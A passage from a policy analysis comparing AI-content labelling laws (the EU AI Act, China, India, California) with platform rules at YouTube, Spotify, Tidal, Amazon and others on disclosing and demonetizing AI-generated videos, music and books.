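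The case for secrecy is strongest for audio detectors, since someone who knows which traces exposed a song can edit them out. But Deezer's researchers have already published an explanation of those traces, and a spammer with many accounts can experiment to see what gets flagged. Secrecy therefore mainly stops casual evaders, while an honest musician with one account has no good way to run the same tests.

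The argument is much weaker for repetitive videos, because the evidence is in the videos. If YouTube named the eight lighthouse episodes that its reviewer found too similar, the creator could exploit this only by making different episodes, which is the rule's purpose. YouTube could still keep secret how many repetitive videos it allows per channel.

The DSA allows this distinction. Explanations must be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which probably lets a platform keep secret how a detector works. But it is hard to see what circumstances would justify withholding which videos or songs were at fault.

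Platforms could also let producers submit their own evidence. A musician who recorded a song on a computer usually has the project file and might need ten minutes to find and send it. Faking such files for 1,000 generated songs would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. The musician's advantage would shrink if AI tools could produce convincing project files. A singer who records in one take on a phone may also have nothing to send.

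Platforms could also show the evidence to a dispute body but not to the producer. The body could check a detector's score and ask how the detector performs on similar music, without telling the producer how to evade it. Platforms would have to cooperate much more than they do now, since they often fail to send these bodies even the disputed content.

Error rates are the easiest thing to disclose. Article 15 already requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A single average for all of a company's software would hardly help a musician, but a separate false-positive rate for "fully AI" decisions would help her argue that the detector had made a mistake. Publishing that rate would give almost no help to people trying to avoid detection.

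## Labelling laws and platform rules: which moves first, and which binds

The Digital Services Act limits how a platform may treat creators in Europe, but the platform still decides which videos earn money. Newer laws on AI-made media in the EU, China, India and California also leave that decision to platforms. These laws mostly require marks and labels that help software or people recognize AI content, so a video that complies with all of them may still earn no money.

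### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. People and organizations that use a generator professionally must tell the audience when they publish a deep fake, or an AI-written text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. They can leave the label off a text if a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

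Both duties began on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2 to start marking. The stated aim was to let companies adapt "without disrupting the market". Creators got no delay, although they don't have to label deep fakes they made before August 2.

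A platform has no duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act when it only hosts AI content that other people made. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marks on realistic fakes as one way to do so.

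A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 gives companies a standard way to show they comply with Article 50. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code calls for AI providers to combine several kinds of marks, including digitally signed metadata. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on November 18. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for AI providers but not the one for professional users. TikTok, Spotify, Deezer, Amazon and the music generator Suno were not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 50 and can expect more questions from regulators.

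China gives labeling duties to more parties. Under its labeling measures of September 2025, AI services must put visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and must add hidden marks to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for those marks and label a file as AI-made if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI content if they find other traces. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and no one may maliciously remove or forge a label.

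India's amended IT Rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, also rely on platforms. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic posts, according to Chambers and Partners. Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026) reports that the rules exclude routine editing and good-faith educational or design work. The rules also cut the time for obeying a removal order from 36 hours to three. A platform that ignores them risks losing its legal immunity for what users post.

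California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. In October 2025 the state postponed these duties from January to August 2, 2026, and added new ones for large platforms. From January 1, 2027, those platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it. The ban on removal targets the loss of provenance data that audits of platforms had found.

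| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users | Label deep fakes and some texts | August 2, 2026 |
| China's labeling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Mark, check, declare and label | September 1, 2025 |
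| India's IT Rules | Platforms, with extra duties for large ones | Get declarations, check them, label posts | February 20, 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | Embed hidden disclosures, offer visible ones, provide a detector | August 2, 2026 |
| The same act, as amended | Large platforms | Show provenance data and keep it in the file | January 1, 2027 |

### When a hobby becomes a professional activity

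The EU's labeling duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use of AI. The European Commission treats any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. The AI Act therefore requires a label from someone who earns regular ad revenue from realistic AI videos, but not from someone who posts the same videos for fun.

This makes a platform's payment decision legally important. When YouTube accepts a hobbyist into its Partner Program and starts paying them, they probably acquire a duty under EU law. If YouTube later demonetizes the channel and they have no other income from it, the duty might disappear. The change is unlikely to matter much on YouTube, because it requires every uploader to disclose realistic AI content, whether or not they are paid.

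The duty also covers creators outside Europe who post deep fakes on the globally accessible internet. A Pakistani creator with a monetized channel is in principle as responsible as a French one, but it is hard to see how a European authority would collect a fine in Pakistan.

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses the limit is whichever is lower. Suppose a creator in Lisbon earns €18,000 a year from realistic AI videos and counts as a small business. The largest possible fine is

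€18,000 × 3% = €540.

If YouTube suspended her from the Partner Program for 90 days, she would lose about €4,500. The platform's penalty is therefore far heavier than the law's for a small creator. For the companies that make generators, the law's penalty is far heavier. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and 3% of that is $10.5 billion.

Even a €540 fine could deter people if regulators imposed it often enough. In the earlier disclosure example, a label cost a creator 42 cents on a $6 video. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, the fine makes labeling the better choice once authorities catch about one unlabeled video in 1,300.

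### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of the EU's labelling rules may still be limited. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, such as a video generator inside YouTube. National authorities supervise independent creators, but many countries were slow to set these authorities up. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that only eight of 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points. By June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had designated both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires, 12 were partly ready and six had designated none.

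Poland's new AI authority began work on October 28. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) describes it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, and notes that common technical standards for marking were still unfinished on December 2. No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December, which is unsurprising because the duty to label was four months old and the grace period for older generators had only just ended.

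Anyone can file a complaint about a missing label. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened a public complaint tool for cases that fall to the AI Office. Complaints about individual creators will depend on whether the creator's country has an authority that can handle them.

China's internet regulator announced a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, several months before the broader measures took effect. Missing labels were among the campaign's targets. There is little public information about penalties for missing labels in India or California.

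### Which came first

Platforms wrote many of their rules before the corresponding laws applied, but lawmakers had often proposed the idea earlier.

| Date | Law | Platform rule |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with a duty to disclose deep fakes | |
| January 2023 | China requires labels on some AI-made or AI-altered content | |
| September 2023 | | Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content |
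| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act; California passes its AI Transparency Act | YouTube requires disclosure of realistic AI video |
| July 2025 | | YouTube renames its rule on mass-produced videos; Meta penalizes copied content |
| September 2025 | China's wider labeling measures take effect | Spotify announces rules on voice clones and spam |
| February 2026 | India's amended IT Rules take effect | |
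| March 2026 | | X suspends payment for undisclosed AI war videos |
| July 2026 | | YouTube denies ad revenue to AI personas on sensitive topics; Tidal ends royalties for wholly AI-generated music |
| August 2026 | Article 50 and California's duties for AI providers begin | |
| September 2026 | | Amazon cuts its limit to two new titles per format a week; Spotify begins showing AI Persona badges |
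| December 2026 | The EU's marking duty reaches older generators | Meta announces limits on undisclosed AI content; YouTube announces an end to subscription payouts for fully AI-generated songs; Tidal's ban begins |
| January 2027 | California's duties for large platforms begin | |

Whether platforms or lawmakers acted first on disclosure depends on what one counts. YouTube's rule predates the EU duty by more than two years, but the Commission had proposed a similar duty in 2021, and China already required some labels when YouTube acted. None of these laws sets conditions for ad revenue or royalties, which are left to platform rules.

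### An AI doctor, an AI song and a book

The example of Dr. Mira, the invented AI physician from the YouTube section, shows how little labelling laws and platform rules overlap. Suppose her owner lives in Lisbon and sells sleep guides through the channel. Those sales make the activity professional even without ads.

The company that provides the video generator must mark the file. If Dr. Mira is a deep fake, the owner must add a visible label. The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. Dr. Mira probably counts even though she resembles no particular doctor, because the European Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and its guidelines mention realistic AI personas.

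Deep fakes that are evidently artistic or fictional qualify for lighter disclosure, but a video that gives health information doesn't. Viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see Dr. Mira, so a note hidden in a menu would not be enough. The owner may use YouTube's label if it meets this standard. For viewers in India, YouTube must also ask the owner about AI use, check the answer and label the video.

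The label meets the owner's disclosure duty under Article 50, but the channel still can't earn ad revenue under YouTube's persona rule. The lighthouse cartoon looks unrealistic enough to need no label under EU law, but it could also lose ad revenue if its episodes are repetitive.

If a producer types one prompt into a music generator and sends the resulting country song to every streaming service, the generator's provider must mark the audio. It is less clear whether the producer must also disclose the song's origin. The Commission cites AI music in the style of an existing artist as an example of an artistic deep fake, which needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the listener's enjoyment. If the song has an invented voice and resembles nobody's style, one could argue that disclosure is still required because the voice might plausibly belong to a real person, but no court has ruled on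 this.

The producer's income depends on each service's rules, which range from paying normal royalties for genuine plays (Spotify) to deleting the track (Tidal). Labelling the track accurately does not improve the producer's position under any of these rules.

The pattern is reversed for books, where EU law requires more disclosure than Amazon does. One of the Commission's examples is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed. Its author must tell readers about the AI, whereas Amazon only requires a private declaration to the company. An AI-written mushroom guide would probably need a label too, since the guidelines treat public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest, but AI-written fantasy novels are exempt.

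These differences are mostly deliberate. Labeling laws are meant to prevent deception about where content came from, so their requirements depend on whether AI made it and whether people might be misled. Payment rules also depend on whether a video is repetitive, how many books an author has uploaded, or whether a song dilutes the royalty pool. A government that tried to decide which cartoons have "creative, educational, or other value" would face serious free speech problems.

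### Are private rules faster?

When Google signed the EU code in July, it warned about regulatory complexity in an unsettled technical field, according to PPC Land. That argument favors flexible private rules, because a help page is easier to revise than a statute if the technology keeps changing.

X announced its rule on AI war videos within days of the start of the war with Iran, which is the best evidence that platforms can act quickly. The EU's duty on deep fakes took effect more than five years after it was proposed. By then, people had made and posted most of the videos that legislators had worried about in 2021.

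But laws can also move quickly. India published a draft in October 2025 and had its final rules in force four months later. Mondaq notes that platforms got ten days to make the necessary technical changes, while Tidal gave 15 days' notice of its ban on AI music. India's speed also had drawbacks. Chambers and Partners raise doubts about due process, freedom of expression and whether platforms can comply at all.

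Private rules also have the advantage that they apply in every country where a platform pays creators and affect income directly. X can stop paying an account in Kenya without the help of a Kenyan court. But it can't put this pressure on accounts it never paid. A legal duty covers a business that makes money from deep fakes through sponsorship or scams, even if no platform has ever paid it.

On this evidence, platforms usually set rules on what earns money before lawmakers do, and those rules often restrict small producers more than the law does. The evidence does not support the broader claim that platform rules outpace law in general.

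### Do private rules support the law?

The Commission wants platforms to help with labelling. Its guidelines let creators meet their own legal duty with a platform's labelling tool, so they don't each have to design a label. Google also presents its technology as a contribution, and Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the company has worked with Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia, OpenAI and others on marking. Watermarks are more useful when many generators use the same ones, because a platform can then check for a few formats instead of dozens.

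The share of AI files that end up with a label through marking is roughly

L = m × s × r,

where m is the share that carry a mark when they leave the generator, s is the share of those that still have it at upload, and r is the share of surviving marks that the platform turns into a label. Article 50(2) mainly raises m. China's ban on removing labels helps s, and the platform duties in China, India and California should raise r.

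In Rijsbosch and colleagues' September 2026 test, 15 of the 17 files (88%) carried machine-readable signals at upload, and platforms labeled 61% of the uploads. If these signals were their only evidence, platforms labeled about 69% of the marked uploads (r). Marking every file would then raise the labeled share from 61% to 69%, while labeling every file that was already marked would raise it to 88%. The sample is small, and platforms sometimes use other clues, but the results suggest that the EU has put its firmest duty on marking, the stage that was already working best.

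The law can also support platforms' payment rules. YouTube uses watermarks to help find fully AI-generated songs, so every generator that starts marking its output because of Article 50 gives YouTube better evidence for cutting payouts. The risk of losing payouts also gives producers a reason to remove the mark or choose a generator that does not comply with the law.

Like the audio detectors, though, a mark can support a label for AI involvement but can't show whether AI did everything, which Tidal and YouTube need to know.

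### Where law changed what platforms do

China offers the clearest case. WeChat, Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, introduced tools for declaring or labelling AI content around the time the September 2025 measures took effect. The measures required them to label suspected AI content, while platforms elsewhere could decide for themselves whether to do so.

In India, the state also regulates through the platforms' own contracts. Bar and Bench reports that platforms must remind users at least every three months that breaking platform rules can lead to immediate suspension. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes a broader duty to detect certain content proactively. Both duties require platforms to change their systems, but there is less evidence of how well the new systems work.

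In Europe, the evidence is mostly timing. YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content out of the expanded description in May 2026, three months before Article 50 applied. The old placement would have been hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that disclosures must be easy to notice. Meta announced its limits on undisclosed AI content on December 2, the day the EU's grace period for older generators ended. Neither change had to happen when it did, and Meta's Oversight Board had already asked for clearer AI labels. Still, a company expecting a legal deadline has good reason to update its rules around the same time.

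### Do private rules weaken the law?

Critics such as the advocacy group What To Fix have good evidence that private rules are unstable. During 2026, YouTube narrowed its disclosure rule and rewrote its text on repetitive videos at least twice, and X closed a payment program. The platforms could make these changes without approval from legislatures or creators.

Private rules also tend to follow the interests of whoever has leverage. YouTube's controls on ad revenue grew out of an advertiser boycott, and it announced its new rule on AI songs after months of lobbying by music executives. Small producers who used licensed AI models had no one representing them in those talks. Still, advertisers and labels can be right about a problem, and human musicians may well benefit from the song rule.

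It is harder to show that private rules have persuaded legislators to wait. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI content. Congress had passed no general labeling law by the end of 2025. The promises may have reduced the pressure for one, but Congress has also failed to pass many technology laws when companies had made no such promises.

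There is better evidence that lawmakers rely on voluntary measures while a law takes shape. The EU left the practical details of Article 50 to a voluntary code, and regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) found that the final code relaxed some of the first draft's requirements but added technical detail elsewhere. The Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company can therefore follow the code and still be in breach, which limits how far the code softens the law.

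Meta signed the code but warned that too many labels could be "overwhelming people", PPC Land reports. India's October 2025 draft rules would have required a label covering at least a tenth of an image or the first tenth of an audio clip, but the final rules dropped that requirement. MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026) describes the labelling rule as diluted, and Mondaq attributes the narrower scope to stakeholder feedback.

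This shows lobbying and its likely effects, but the arguments were about cost and confusing labels. None of these companies appears to have told legislators that demonetization makes a labeling law unnecessary. The EU delay lasted four months and applied only to marking by older generators, so it is weak evidence that private rules have displaced a law. The criticism about accountability is much stronger than the claim about delay.

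### Judging the output of one's own tools

Several companies that judge AI content also sell or promote tools for making it. Google offers the music generator Lyria and AI tools for advertisers, and PPC Land calls it the largest supplier of AI advertising tools. Amazon offers synthetic narration and translation to the authors it pays. Meta and the company that owns X have their own image generators.

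Google's position is the most complicated. Under the AI Act it must mark what its generators produce, and it also supplies the SynthID watermark. As YouTube's owner, it decides how prominently to label that output and whether the output earns money. YouTube has not published its test for "fully AI" songs, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if it set the test to permit typical use of Lyria.

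The published rules don't obviously favor the platforms' own AI tools. YouTube says musicians who get help from AI can still earn revenue, whether they use Lyria or a similar product, and its AI label is harder to remove from videos made with its own tools. Amazon is also stricter about labeling content made with its own tools than content made with other companies' AI, and it pays a lower royalty on audiobooks that use its synthetic narrator.

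Bias could even disadvantage a company's own customers. Google can presumably detect its own watermark more reliably than it can identify songs from a rival generator that adds no watermark. A Lyria user might then lose subscription revenue while someone using an obscure generator keeps it. Google would have a commercial reason to fix that, either by improving its detector or by being more lenient toward songs made with Lyria.

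The larger conflict is probably over the volume of AI content. A company that earns money when people generate videos, and again when other people watch them, has more reason to remove the AI content that annoys viewers and advertisers than to discourage AI content as a whole. YouTube's current rules are consistent with that incentive, but also with an honest belief that AI is a legitimate tool.

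The EU's Omnibus puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large platforms, which it already supervises under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can therefore examine a generator's marks and the platform's labels together, but neither law requires it to check whether payment decisions favor the company's own tools. An auditor could test for such favoritism by comparing demonetization rates for similar videos made with Google's generators and with rivals'. YouTube could supply much of the data, since it knows which videos its own tools made and can read the marks that other generators add.
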